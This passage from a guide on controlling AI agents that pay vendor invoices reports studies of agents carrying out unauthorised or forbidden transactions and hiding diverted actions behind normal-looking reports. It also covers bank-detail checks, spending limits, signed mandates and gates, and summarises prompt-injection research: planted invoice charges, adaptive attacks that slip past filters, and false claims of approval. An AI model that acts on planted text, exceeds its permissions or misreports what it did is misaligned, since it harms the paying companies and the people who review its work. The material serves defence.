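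An incoming call doesn't count as confirmation of a change to bank details. Among the affected organisations in AFP's survey, 30% had received fraudulent phone calls, and some of the callers wanted to change bank details. A thief may also ask the company to update the vendor's phone number first and the bank account months later, so that the confirmation call goes to the thief. Changes to contact details therefore need the same control, with the call going to the old number.

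A second person approves the change after comparing the account number the vendor read out with the one in the request. The approver also needs the first employee's note of the call, in a field the agent cannot fill in. Otherwise, an agent could copy "confirmed by phone" from a fraudulent email into the request, and the approver might mistake it for the employee's note.

The company next notifies the vendor's existing contacts that it has changed the account. The notice should go to at least two contacts or by two routes, because a message sent only to a mailbox the thief controls will accomplish nothing. This step takes little effort, and vendors sometimes expose fraud. They supplied 11% of the tips in the ACFE's cases, although those were frauds by employees.

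Finally, the company holds the first payment to the new account for a few working days, which gives the vendor time to object. AFP similarly advises that allowing more time before payments in general can help prevent fraud, and that emergency payments deserve close examination. The gate should enforce the hold so that an invented deadline can't shorten it.

It is difficult to say how well these controls work. AFP asked its respondents to rate eight measures against BEC, and they rated calling a known contact on a number from official records the most effective. Some 94% of organisations had adopted it, and 63% called it very effective, compared with 42% for staff training. These ratings are respondents' opinions of a control their own organisations use. Many organisations still lose money even though nearly all have adopted the call. People may sometimes skip it, or the losses may come by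 other routes, such as forged cheques, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations. The ACFE finds that anti-fraud controls are associated with lower losses and quicker detection, but well-run companies may have both the controls and the better results for other reasons.

### A $48,000 invoice with a new account number

Suppose a machine-parts supplier sends an invoice for $48,000, due on Friday. The order and the delivery match, but the account number on the invoice isn't the one on file. If the supplier really has changed banks, the week might go like this:

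| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday morning | The agent notices the new number and opens a change request. The gate holds payments to the supplier |
| Monday afternoon | A clerk calls the supplier on the number in the master file. The supplier's bookkeeper confirms the invoice and reads out the new account number |
| Tuesday | A manager outside accounts payable compares the numbers, reads the clerk's note and approves the change. The company notifies the supplier's existing contacts |
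| Wednesday to Friday | The $48,000 waits. An objection from the supplier would stop it |
| Next Monday | Someone in finance releases the payment, three days late |

If the request is a fraud, the bookkeeper says on Monday afternoon that the supplier has not changed banks, and the clerk rejects the request. The clerk should also ask about the invoice number and the amount, since a thief who controls the supplier's mailbox can forge the whole invoice. If the invoice is genuine, the company pays the old account on Friday, on time. The supplier also learns that someone may be reading its email, and its other customers would probably want to know that too.

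The agent might also fail to notice the new number. The payment then goes to the account already on file, which is the right one if the request is fraudulent. If the supplier has closed that account, the money should come back, and the company loses some time.

### Adding a vendor

New vendors are harder to verify than changed bank details, because there is no phone number already on file to call. The number on the vendor's website is not a safe substitute, since a scammer may have built the site for the fraud. The Journal of Accountancy describes scammers who set up contact numbers answered by AI voice agents, which sound like real staff and follow a script. Calling such a number does not verify the vendor, even if the voice on the line confirms the details.

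Before anyone adds a new vendor, the employee who ordered the goods should confirm the order and explain how they found the supplier. This would probably have stopped the October invoices, provided the clerk called the executive who had supposedly forwarded them instead of replying to the email. Once the employee has confirmed the order, a clerk can look the company up in an official business register and get a phone number from a source the vendor didn't supply.

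An insider can defeat some of these checks, since the employee who confirms the order may own the vendor. An agent with read-only access can help look for such vendors. Jonathan Marks, the BDO investigator, advises searching the vendor list for entries that have a post office box address or share a bank account with another vendor. It is also sensible to compare vendors' account numbers with those on the payroll, although a company may prefer to have ordinary software do this and show the agent only the matches. A second person approves the new vendor, and the company holds the first payment, as it does after a bank-detail change.

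### What the banks check

Some banks compare the name a payer enters with the name on the receiving account and warn the payer if they differ. The service is called Confirmation of Payee in the UK and Verification of Payee in the EU. It is meant to address a weakness in ordinary transfer instructions, which can pair the right vendor's name with someone else's account number.

Checking the account owner's name against the payee's could have helped in the FBI's Missouri case. The buyer received an email that appeared to come from a title company, which handles property sales, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to an account owned by the victim of a different scam. The owner's name would presumably not have matched the title company's, and a warning might have made the buyer stop.

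Name matching will miss a thief who opens an account under the name the payer expects. A fake vendor called Northside Consulting will pass if its bank account is in that name. So will a shell company with a name very close to a real vendor's, if the payer has entered the shell's name in its master file. A fraudster can also explain a mismatch in advance, for example by claiming that the vendor now collects its bills through a finance company. The check does not establish whether the payer owes the money.

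Honest vendors also cause mismatches, since many trade under one name and bank under another. Staff who see these warnings every week may start to click past them. Sending each mismatch to the person who handles bank-detail changes is safer, and the agent should not be able to dismiss it.

In the United States, Nacha sets the rules for the ACH network, which carries ordinary transfers between bank accounts. According to AFP's summary, Nacha's 2026 rules require risk-based monitoring for fraud, including BEC. The first phase began on March 20, 2026, and covered the banks that send payments, the larger companies that originate them, and the larger receiving banks. The second, on June 22, extended the duty to all other originators and receiving banks. A business that pays its vendors by ACH may therefore have its own monitoring duties, and should ask its bank what the bank expects.

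Nacha's rules don't cover wire transfers. In AFP's survey, criminals used wire transfers in 49% of the email fraud and ACH credits, in which the payer sends the money, in 31%. Neither the survey nor the FBI's figures can show whether the rules work, because both cover 2025, before either phase of the rules began.

Monitoring by the receiving bank can stop a payment that every check at the paying company has missed. In April 2025 a city government office in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the fraudulent account from the Missouri case. The city was lucky that the thieves had reused this account, because the FBI had already asked the receiving bank to freeze it. The bank questioned the new transfer with the sending bank, which recalled the money.

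### Whether the delay is worth it

Suppose the supplier charges a late fee of 1.5% a month on the $48,000 invoice. A three-day delay then costs about $72. If the call and the approval take 40 minutes of staff time, worth perhaps $30, the procedure costs roughly $100. It pays for itself if it stops one $48,000 theft in every 480 changes.

A company might recover some of a stolen payment, which weakens the case for the procedure a little. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts that it took up, or 58%. But that figure covers 3,900 incidents of every type in which the team was able to act, so it is a poor guide to what a company could recover if it learned of the theft from a reminder a month later. In AFP's survey, 20% of affected organisations recovered nothing. Even if companies always recovered half the money, the procedure would pay for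 itself at one theft per 240 changes. If the supplier bills every month, thieves could also take a second payment before anyone noticed.

Bank-detail changes are also rare compared with invoices. If a tenth of a company's 500 vendors changed banks in a year, the company would have 50 changes to confirm. At 40 minutes each, that would take about 33 hours. Thousands of other invoices would go through without these steps, so the company would keep most of the time the agent saves.

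The delay falls hardest on small vendors, some of which need the money on time to pay their own staff. Companies can reduce the problem by asking vendors to announce a new account well before the next invoice, so that the hold ends before payment is due. In a genuine emergency, a company could shorten the hold after a second call to a different person at the vendor, but it shouldn't skip the first call, however good the reason sounds. The October emails, for example, offered a discount worth about $8,800 for paying quickly.

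## Formal analysis: how much loss a transaction limit allows

The invoices in the October emails were for about $88,000. With a $5,000 limit per payment, the policy gate would have blocked payment of any of them, even if the agent had believed the emails.

A transaction limit caps the size of a loss but does little to reduce its likelihood. A hidden instruction will presumably fool an agent with a $5,000 limit as often as one with a $500,000 limit. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a published scheme for letting agents spend money. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, treats every agent as a potential attacker, and relies on constraints to limit the worst case.

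Limits matter most for payments that no person reviews. If someone approves every payment, the limit is a second check. Many companies will want small, routine payments to go through without review, and for those the limit may be the last control left.

### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | Nothing above $5,000 | Any number of payments just below $5,000 |
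| Per vendor | $8,000 a month to any one vendor | Another $8,000 to each other vendor |
| Cumulative | $25,000 a month in all | Another $25,000 next month |
| Number of payments | Ten a week | Ten very large payments |
| Approved vendors only | The 40 vendors on a list | Overpaying a vendor on the list |
| Approval threshold | A person approves anything above $500 | Anything up to $500, unseen |

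A ceiling blocks payments above a set amount, while an approval threshold sends them to a person for review. The *Agent Governance Protocol* from BIAN, a banking industry body, gives an example that uses both. A procurement agent may spend up to £2,000 on office supplies, needs a person's approval above £500, and loses its permission after 24 hours unless someone renews it.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* offers most of these limits, along with a range of permitted dates. It identifies each allowed payee by an ID, a name and, optionally, a website. That may be enough for buying from online shops, but a company that pays vendors by bank transfer should also tie each payee to an account number.

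If each vendor has a limit of $8,000 per month, an agent with 40 vendors could spend $320,000 a month, and each new vendor raises that total by $8,000 without anyone changing a limit. Dakota, which supplies software for agent payments, therefore doesn't let a customer add a payee to a spending rule unless the rule also caps the total amount or number of payments. Replacing one payee with another counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with its full limit unspent.

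### Split payments and month ends

A $5,000 limit per payment alone allows twenty payments of $4,900, or $98,000, which is more than the total of the October invoices. With a monthly limit of $25,000 as well, the gate allows five of these payments, totaling $24,500, and rejects the sixth because it would bring the total to $29,400.

If the total resets on the first of the month, a thief can use the monthly limit twice in two days. Five payments on March 31 and five more on April 1 come to $49,000, yet each month stays within its limit. A rolling window prevents this by adding up payments from the last 30 days, so the March 31 payments count toward the limit until April 30. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, combines rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals so that a thief can't take the whole month's allowance in one day.

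Even a rolling limit allows the loss to grow for as long as nobody notices. If the limit is L dollars per 30 days and a theft lasts D days, the most a thief can take is L times the number of 30-day periods, D/30, rounded up to a whole number. With a $25,000 limit, the maximum loss is $25,000 if the company notices within a week, $50,000 after 45 days and $325,000 after a year. The typical employee fraud in the ACFE's cases went undetected for 12 months, so the last figure is plausible.

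Finding a theft quickly can therefore limit losses more than setting a low limit. With the higher limit, a company that finds the theft within 30 days loses at most $25,000. With a $5,000 limit, a company that takes a year to notice could lose $65,000.

Genuine payments also count toward the limit. If they normally use $18,000 of the $25,000, a thief who waits until they have gone out can take only $7,000. A thief who goes first can take the full $25,000, but the gate then refuses genuine payments and somebody is likely to ask why. A thief who takes $3,000 a month is harder to catch, and no limit that leaves room for ordinary business will prevent that.

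### Counting changes instead of dollars

The limits described so far treat every payment alike. When the danger is a payment to the wrong recipient, limiting the number of changed recipients can help. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked out how much difference this makes. Three of the four authors list FluxA, a payments company, as an affiliation.

In their example, a finance agent has to make one payout of 12 units and three of 4 units each. The payer won't be there to supervise, so they approve two possible recipients for each payout in advance, an original and an alternative, along with a rule that at most one payout may switch to its alternative. Someone later decides to switch the 12-unit payout, but the payouts fall due before the payment software can verify that decision. By then, an attacker has taken control of the agent. The attacker can't invent a recipient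 or an amount, but has valid permission for all eight possible payments.

Gaps like this already occur between correcting a payment and cancelling the old one. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of the City University of New York, which paid $544 twice because someone cashed the original cheque before the university stopped it. The university never got the money back.

One possible control is a cap on the total that goes to alternative recipients. The cap has to be at least 12, or an honest switch of the largest payout would fail. The other control is a quota of one switch, whatever its size. The attacker's best move differs:

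| Payout | Correct recipient | Attack under a cap of 12 | Attack under a quota of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Alternative | Original (wrong) | Original (wrong) |
| 4 | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Alternative (wrong) |
| 4 | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| 4 | Original | Alternative (wrong) | Original |
| Total paid wrongly | | 24 | 16 |

Under the cap, the three small switches add up to exactly 12, so the software accepts them all. The quota stops the second switch.

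No rule can get the loss below 16 with the same information. If the payer had decided to switch the second payout instead of the first, the payments in the last column would all have been correct, and the software would have had to make them on time. The requests, signatures and balances are identical in that situation and in the attack, so any rule that lets the honest payments through will also let the attack through. To do better, the software needs something new that it can trust, such as a signed and current statement of the payer's decision, or the cancellation of the old permissions before the money moves.

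The general theorem covers a batch of n payments of which at most q may switch. Payment i is worth aᵢ if it goes to the original recipient and bᵢ if it goes to the alternative. The worst total that a quota of q allows is

D(q) = max [ Σ aᵢ (for i in I) + Σ bⱼ (for j in J) ],

where I and J are sets of payments with no member in common and at most q members each. I holds the payments that should have switched and didn't, and J holds those that switched and shouldn't have. The theorem states that no rule that lets every approved plan finish on time has a worst case below D(q).

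A payment can wrongly go to its original recipient only if it was supposed to switch, and at most q were. The quota also allows at most q wrong switches. D(q) is therefore the most an attacker can achieve, and the replay of an honest plan shows that no rule can prevent it. If each alternative has the same amount as its original, D(q) is the sum of the 2q largest payments, or 12 + 4 = 16 in the example.

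The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The payer has approved every combination of up to q switches, and there is enough money for any of them.
- Each permission works only once.
- The attacker can't forge a signature or alter the count.
- Nothing the software can see before the deadline distinguishes one approved plan from another.

The last is the most demanding, and a company can often arrange for it to be false.

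To compare the quota with a cap, Zheng and colleagues also assume equal amounts and enough time for any mixture of payments to go through. The cap then allows H + K, where H is the sum of the q largest payments and K is the largest total an attacker can assemble from the rest without exceeding H. The quota allows H + S, where S is the sum of the next q largest payments. In the example, H and K are both 12 and S is 4. The quota never allows more than the cap, and they allow the same amount when all the payments are equal or when at least half of them may switch.

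Its advantage over the cap can't exceed (n − 2q) / (2(n − q)). For four payments and one switch, that limit is a third, which equals the improvement from 24 to 16. The 12, 4, 4, 4 example therefore shows the largest advantage possible for a batch of that size.

With more ordinary amounts the gains are smaller. Zheng and colleagues calculated worst cases for batches built from 356,613 simulated transactions and from 1,980 payments in a catalogue of test scenarios:

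| Payments in batch | Switches allowed | Reduction, simulated transactions | Reduction, test catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8.20% | 2.88% |
| 16 | 4 | 16.23% | 10.12% |
| 64 | 16 | 16.88% | 12.52% |
| 64 | 1 | 1.32% | 0.58% |
| 64 | 32 | 0% | 0% |

On the catalogue's original payment sequences, with one switch allowed, the reduction was 2.69%. In a test on real payment-control software with eight payments and two switches, the worst wrong total fell by 13.74%, and all 37 approved plans still went through.

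These percentages are worst cases that the researchers computed using made-up recipients and permitted switches, so they don't predict how much a company would save. The researchers disclose that they also tried larger batches and quotas after their earlier results had shown small gains. The theorem doesn't depend on these choices. Using it doesn't require a special product either, since Zheng and colleagues point out that a correctly configured manual count gives the same protection.

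For accounts payable, the result about waiting is probably more useful than the quota. If the 12-unit payout can wait until the software has verified the payer's decision, only the three small payouts are at risk, and the worst-case loss falls to 8 under either control. If every payout can wait, it falls to zero. A company that holds payments to a vendor while it confirms a bank-detail change is already doing this. The quota is for payments that can't wait, which should be rare among vendor invoices.

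### Signed spending mandates

Inside one company, a limit can be a setting that the policy gate reads, but other firms that handle the payment can't see that setting. AP2 therefore uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may spend. A digital signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key, and it no longer matches the document if anyone alters it.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how this works when the user is absent. The user reads the limits on a screen that ordinary software controls and approves them. This creates an "open" mandate, which sets limits without naming a particular purchase. The mandate also contains a public key that identifies the agent's signature, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it. The mandate should expire as soon as the task allows.

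When the agent finds something to buy, the seller signs the final order. The agent then signs a "closed" mandate for that order, which states the exact payee and amount. The firm that provides the payment method checks the signatures and compares the closed mandate with each limit in the open one, again in ordinary code. If a limit is a budget, the firm adds the new amount to everything already spent under the open mandate.

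A deceived agent might sign two closed mandates at once, each within the limits. AP2 forbids signing the second until the agent has a receipt showing that the first was rejected, but it allows, and does not require, the firms checking payments to refuse overlapping mandates. The rule therefore depends partly on the agent's side, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it. This helps only if the model has no other way to use the key. Experiments are needed to determine how well mandates withstand a determined attacker.

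Google designed AP2 for shopping. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying shoes if the price falls below $100 and concert tickets for no more than $1,000, and it still lists real-time bank transfers as a future feature. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that no implementation was widely adopted early that year, though Google has since handed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. A company can't yet rely on AP2 to pay vendors, but it can borrow the idea of a written limit that names the agent, expires, and becomes invalid if anyone edits it.

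*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to business payments. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells such a system, and the paper describes a design but reports no test of it. In its example, a finance director may approve payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She authorizes a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, and the agent can't pass this authority on.

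A $3,800 invoice from an established vendor is paid without a person approving it. The control software sets aside $3,800 of the month's allowance, then issues a single-use permission for that exact payment. The agent never holds the bank login. This is less strict than having a person approve every payment, but the agent still can't release money by itself.

Later, two $4,000 requests arrive together when $5,000 of the allowance remains. If the software checked both against that amount before recording either, it would pay $8,000. Because it sets the money aside as part of the check, the first request succeeds and the second fails. *AESP* does the same for each of its rolling totals. Blackburn and colleagues add that when the bank doesn't respond, the software must find out whether the payment went through before it tries again, or it may pay twice.

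The agent also prepares a $50,000 payment to a new vendor. Jane and a second approver must both authorise it, and their approval doesn't raise the agent's own limits. The companion paper, *Provable Compliance* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), uses the same delegation to argue that a favourable result from sanctions and identity checks can't release a payment unless the authority, the allowance and any required approvals are also in order.

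Under Jane's delegation, the agent can misspend at most $25,000 a month, and only on approved cloud vendors. If the vendors' bank details are correct, the likely loss is an overpayment that the vendor can refund. A thief would also need to change an account number, which the agent cannot do. Blackburn and colleagues accept that the design won't help if an authorised person believes a false invoice.

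The rule for combining limits also matters. Blackburn and colleagues require a payment to satisfy every applicable limit. Under *AESP*, an agent with several policies may make a payment if any matching policy allows it. If a company sets a $2,000 limit for one vendor but also has a general $5,000 policy, a $4,000 payment to that vendor could go through. Requiring all limits to be met is safer, and anyone buying such software should ask which rule it follows.

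### Choosing a limit

One objection to low limits is that they send too much work to people. Blackburn and colleagues argue that a delegation means little if a person has to confirm every payment. *APEX* (2026) tested spending policies on agents that pay for access to online software services. Blocking requests that would have exceeded the budget cut spending by 27.3%, or $150, but meant that only 52.8% of requests succeeded. In accounts payable, each blocked request leaves a vendor unpaid or adds to someone's queue, and an approver with a long queue may stop reading carefully.

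The company's own invoices are the best place to start. Imagine that it pays 200 a month. Of these, 120 are under $500 and total $18,000, another 50 are between $500 and $5,000 and total $100,000, and the other 30 are larger. With a small allowance for busy months, the choice looks like this:

| Largest unattended payment | Monthly total needed | Invoices a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $25,000 | 80 |
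| $5,000 | $125,000 | 30 |

The higher ceiling saves 50 approvals a month. At five minutes each, that is a little over four hours, worth about $190. It also raises the most the company can lose in a month by $100,000. The saving covers the extra risk only if a thief takes the extra $100,000 less often than about once every 44 years. Nobody has good figures for how often this would happen to a finance agent, but $190 a month looks like too little to justify the risk.

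A better way to reduce the queue is to raise the ceiling for particular vendors, because a company that restricts where money can go can allow larger payments. If the cloud company bills between $3,600 and $4,000 every month, the gate could allow one unattended payment a month of up to $4,200, only to the account on file. Ten such vendors would add at most $42,000 to the monthly exposure, and a thief who controlled the agent could send that money only to those vendors.

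Starting with a low limit also makes sense. *AESP* has an option to send an agent's first payment under a new policy to a person for review, and it requires human authorisation for any change that widens an agent's permissions. Lowering a limit carries much less risk than raising it, so a company can let any one finance employee lower a limit immediately and keep the two-person rule for raising it.

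## Attack experiments: hostile invoices, and checks placed outside the model

How tightly a company should limit an agent depends partly on how often outsiders can deceive it. Researchers measure this by giving agents ordinary tasks, planting hostile text in the documents they read, and counting how often the attack succeeds. In the 2026 experiments, the best models resisted most attacks, but none resisted every attempt by determined attackers. An agent that reads outsiders' documents should therefore not be able to release payments without a check outside the model.

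### Paying a bill from a hostile file

AgentDojo, a set of test environments that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, established the basic design for this research. Its banking section simulates a personal assistant with access to someone's bank account. The assistant has 16 tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and the attacker has nine possible goals, such as a transfer to the attacker's own account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 cases. The original attack used one fixed text, so anyone building a defence could study it in advance.

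*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed text with adaptive attacks. A second language model rewrote each attack up to six times, and its only feedback was the number of cases in which the attack had succeeded. A real thief has about as much information, since they can at least count the payments that arrive.

With no defence in place, the adaptive attack succeeded in 67.4% of the banking cases on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. It succeeded in 10.4% on the newer GPT-5.4-mini and in 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. These are all small, cheap models, but a company that processes thousands of invoices may well choose one.

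PIGuard is a classifier that scores each sentence of an incoming document and removes those that look like planted instructions. It stopped the fixed attack in every case on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested, but it let through 56.3% of the banking cases in the adaptive attack on GPT-4o-mini. In one of them, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had added a small, ordinary-looking charge with the attacker's account number. The charge did not read like a command, so PIGuard left it in, and the agent paid. A busy clerk might have paid it too, since an attack of this kind is essentially invoice fraud.

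Ma and colleagues also sorted the errands by how much the user leaves to the document. A request to change an address to a stated one leaves nothing to it, while a request to pay the bill in a file leaves it the payee and the amount. With PIGuard running on GPT-4o-mini, across banking and two other domains, the attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 31.1% where some details came from the document, and 54.2% where the document determined the whole action, though there were only 24 cases of the last kind. In accounts payable, as in 11 of the 16 banking errands, the user mostly specifies the action and leaves some details to the document.

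### Newer models and more determined attackers

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, attacked newer models much harder. They pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven human experts, who spent 144 hours on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They then tried the whole pool on six models and counted each pairing of a user's errand with an attacker's aim as lost if any attack succeeded. Judging by the percentages, there were probably a little over 40 pairings per model.

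The study tested an unusual defence that converts incoming text to an image before the model reads it. Models learn to follow instructions mainly from text, so they tend to follow the same instructions less readily in an image.

| Model | Pairs lost, ordinary text | Pairs lost, text as picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
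| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had looked very safe in the adaptive test by Ma and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also found that seven fixed attacks had a success rate of only 1.5% against it across AgentDojo. With the pool, the success rate rose to nearly 100%. The pool is a harsh test, since a real thief doesn't know in advance which attack will work and may get only a few tries before somebody notices. Even so, a supplier's claim that its agent blocked 98% of attacks is worth little unless the supplier also describes the attacker.

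The picture defence suits invoices poorly. Many invoices arrive as scans, where any hostile text is already in a picture, so the defence offers no protection. Zhang and colleagues also warn that models are most likely to misread pictures where exact characters matter, as they do in an account number.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test with human attackers, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from the 2025 generation. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Even a 0.5% success rate is a concern, because an attacker can easily send more emails. If attempts were independent, about 140 of them would give an even chance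 of at least one success.

In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final answer to its user also didn't reveal it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, so an agent can evidently carry out a harmful action and then give a normal-looking report. An approver who reads only the agent's summary could therefore approve a diverted payment. The approver needs to see the vendor, account number and amount recorded in the accounting system.

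The leading models have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports results on 1,810 attacks from later rounds of the same competition. In an average scenario, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% was for a single attempt, so Astra is far more resistant. But the attacks were collected before Astra's release, and an attacker who adapted to it might do better. The scenarios also include coding and general computer use, so 8.5% is not a rate for payment agents.

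### A false approval looks like a true one

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, doubt that better training can solve the problem. In their example, an agent receives an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval may be false, but the email contains no disguised command for a filter to find. If the agent ignores such claims to avoid granting false refunds, it will also refuse genuine ones.

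The proof considers two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information, but the approval is real in one and invented by an attacker in the other. The agent must therefore pay with the same probability, p, in both, so it pays the fraudulent request with probability p and refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − p. These two error rates always add up to 1, however capable the model is. The theorem about switched payments relies on the same kind of reasoning.

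The proof applies only to claims the agent cannot check, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such a pair of situations may not exist in every deployment. Their title therefore overstates what they proved. A policy gate that looks up approvals in the accounting system can distinguish a real approval from an invented one. Accounts payable is fairly well suited to such checks because most of the claims that matter are recorded elsewhere. The order is in the purchasing system, and the account number is in the vendor master file.

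Without such a record, agents can often be tricked into actions they aren't permitted to take. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a task that didn't permit it to send anything. A second copy of the same model, which knew the assistant's general instructions, wrote emails intended to make sending seem permitted. These emails got the assistant to send something in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the emails the second copy started from. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of scenarios and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Models may be more careful about sending money than about sending email.

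On 8,400 emails, two filters made by Meta distinguished false claims of authority from neutral requests about as well as chance. Newer models may share this weakness. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on two of Anthropic's 2026 models, reports better resistance to prompt injection but describes Mythos 5.1's acceptance of unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness.

### A valid signature on a manipulated choice

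Signed mandates, which state what an agent may buy, don't solve this problem either. In January 2026, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta's *Whispers of Wealth* tested an early version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol. They built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes in ten trials under each of three conditions.

With honest product descriptions, the agent recommended suitable shoes. When one seller's description contained planted text, the agent ranked that seller's product first in all ten trials, although in six the product clearly conflicted with the user's request. In the remaining ten trials, a malicious user tried to get other customers' details, and the agent exposed them twice. The signatures stayed valid in all of the trials.

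Ten successes in ten trials, all on one model and one request, are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70%. The test also concerned shopping, where an agent chooses among sellers. But the main finding doesn't depend on the exact rate. A signature shows that someone authorised a payment and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reasoning that led to the payment was sound. If an agent confuses two vendors with similar names and an approver signs the result, the bank will receive a validly signed payment to the wrong vendor.

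### Instructions, filters and gates

A company can try to stop a deceived agent by instructing the model, filtering what the model reads, or checking the actions it requests. The tests by Ma and colleagues allow a rough comparison of these approaches on the 144 banking cases under the adaptive attack. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the number of tasks, out of 16, that the agent completed without an attack.

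| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4%; 9 | 10.4%; 10 | 13.2%; 15 |
| Reminder not to obey documents | 54.2%; 9 | 1.4%; 13 | 4.2%; 15 |
| PIGuard filter | 56.3%; 9 | 6.3%; 13 | 9.0%; 16 |
| Progent | 10.4%; 8 | 2.1%; 11 | 6.9%; 13 |
| CaMeL | 0%; 7 | 0%; 7 | 0%; 6 |

Progent and CaMeL restrict the agent's actions. CaMeL was the only defence in the table that stopped every attack. There were only 16 tasks, so a difference of one or two completed tasks means little.

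The reminder did surprisingly well on the newer models, and other evidence suggests that instructions help. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately ambiguous workplace tasks, without planted attacks. Telling the model when it must ask for confirmation cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian got a similar result with 100 emails that each combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, much as a vendor might send an invoice and ask for a change of contact details. GPT-5.2 carried out the forbidden request in 65% of cases, and in 12% when its instructions stated the boundary explicitly. The same change reduced GPT-5.4's rate from 34% to zero. Explicit instructions reduce mistakes, but a company still needs another control to stop any improper payments the agent attempts.

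*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) compared instructions with a policy gate, using computer operations such as deleting files rather than payments. Jing told Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then asked each model to decide on each of 150 requests five times. Together the models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. The five decisions on the same request agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

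In the 78.1% figure, Jing counts a model's request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone will end up confirming its own request. If a person answered instead, some of those operations would not go ahead. The figure is relevant to a company that installs an agent with a strict prompt and leaves it running overnight.

Jing's alternative combined a gate with a separate program that carries out only what the gate has allowed, and used the operating system to restrict what that program can access. The share of disguised attacks that took effect fell from 98.3% with no checks to 7.7% (9 of 117) with the full system. The system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks (11.1%). If a payment gate refused legitimate invoices at the same rate, a company with 200 a month would have to sort out about 22 by hand.

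Much of the protection came from the operating system's restrictions. Without them, the attack rate was 30.8%, because some attacks expressed a forbidden action in a form the gate's rules didn't recognise. In accounts payable, the permissions on the agent's login can provide the same protection. If the login can't edit the vendor master file, a gap in the gate's rules can't lead to a changed bank account. A payment request also has only a few fields, so it should offer fewer ways to disguise a forbidden action than a computer command does.

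Jing designed both the system and the attacks and ran them on a single computer, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere. The 11.1% might be easier to improve than the 7.7%. All refusals of legitimate tasks came from the operating system, whose restrictions were stricter than the gate's rules.

### Approving one exact payment

A gate also has to check that the file about to run is the one a person approved. Jing's first version recorded that someone had approved a request but didn't check whether the file had changed since. When Jing altered files after approval, two of seven altered versions ran and deleted a decoy. Once each approval was valid only for the exact contents of the file, none of the altered versions ran.

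Payments have the same weakness if the system approves a payment number instead of the payment's contents. Take a payment of $12,600 to a packaging supplier, numbered 1042:

| Event | If the approval covers "payment 1042" | If the approval covers the exact payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday: a manager approves $12,600 to the account ending 4471 | The system marks 1042 as approved | The gate stores a fingerprint of the vendor, account, amount, currency and invoice number |
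| Wednesday: the account on the draft changes to one ending 9083 | 1042 is still approved | The draft no longer matches the fingerprint |
| Thursday: the payment is due | $12,600 goes to the account ending 9083 | The gate refuses the payment and alerts the manager |

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the payment's fields, and changing even one digit produces a different code. The gate should recompute it as late as possible, from the instruction about to go to the bank. If the system takes the account number from the vendor master file only when it pays, a change to that file after approval would redirect the payment without altering the draft. The approval therefore has to include the account number itself.

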